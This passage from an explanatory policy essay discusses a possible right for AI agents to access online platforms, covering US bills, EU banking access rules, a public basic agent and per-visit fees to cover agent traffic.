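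Competition law alone is unlikely to create such a right in the United States, where companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. The ACCESS Act, a 2025 bill, covers data portability and connections between platforms, and Senator Mark Warner released a draft AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. Rules for banking have gone further in the European Union, where banks must already give licensed payment apps access to a customer's account if the customer agrees. That is evidence that companies can open their systems without admitting everyone, though licensing a few hundred payment firms is easier than checking millions of personal agents.

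Giving agents a right to access platforms would take power from the platforms, but it wouldn't by itself narrow the gap between users. People with the best agents could gain most from shops newly opened to agents, and people without an agent would gain nothing directly. Combining the right with a public basic agent would help more, because people without an agent would get one and platforms couldn't block it.

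Shops would also want someone to pay for the extra visits. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* reports that, according to platforms, an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. A small fee per visit could cover the cost of that traffic and make up for some lost advertising revenue. At one cent per visit, the restaurant chain that checks 200 suppliers would pay $2 a day, and the café that checks five would pay five cents. But the café could still pay more per crate, because it might buy only two while the chain buys thousands.
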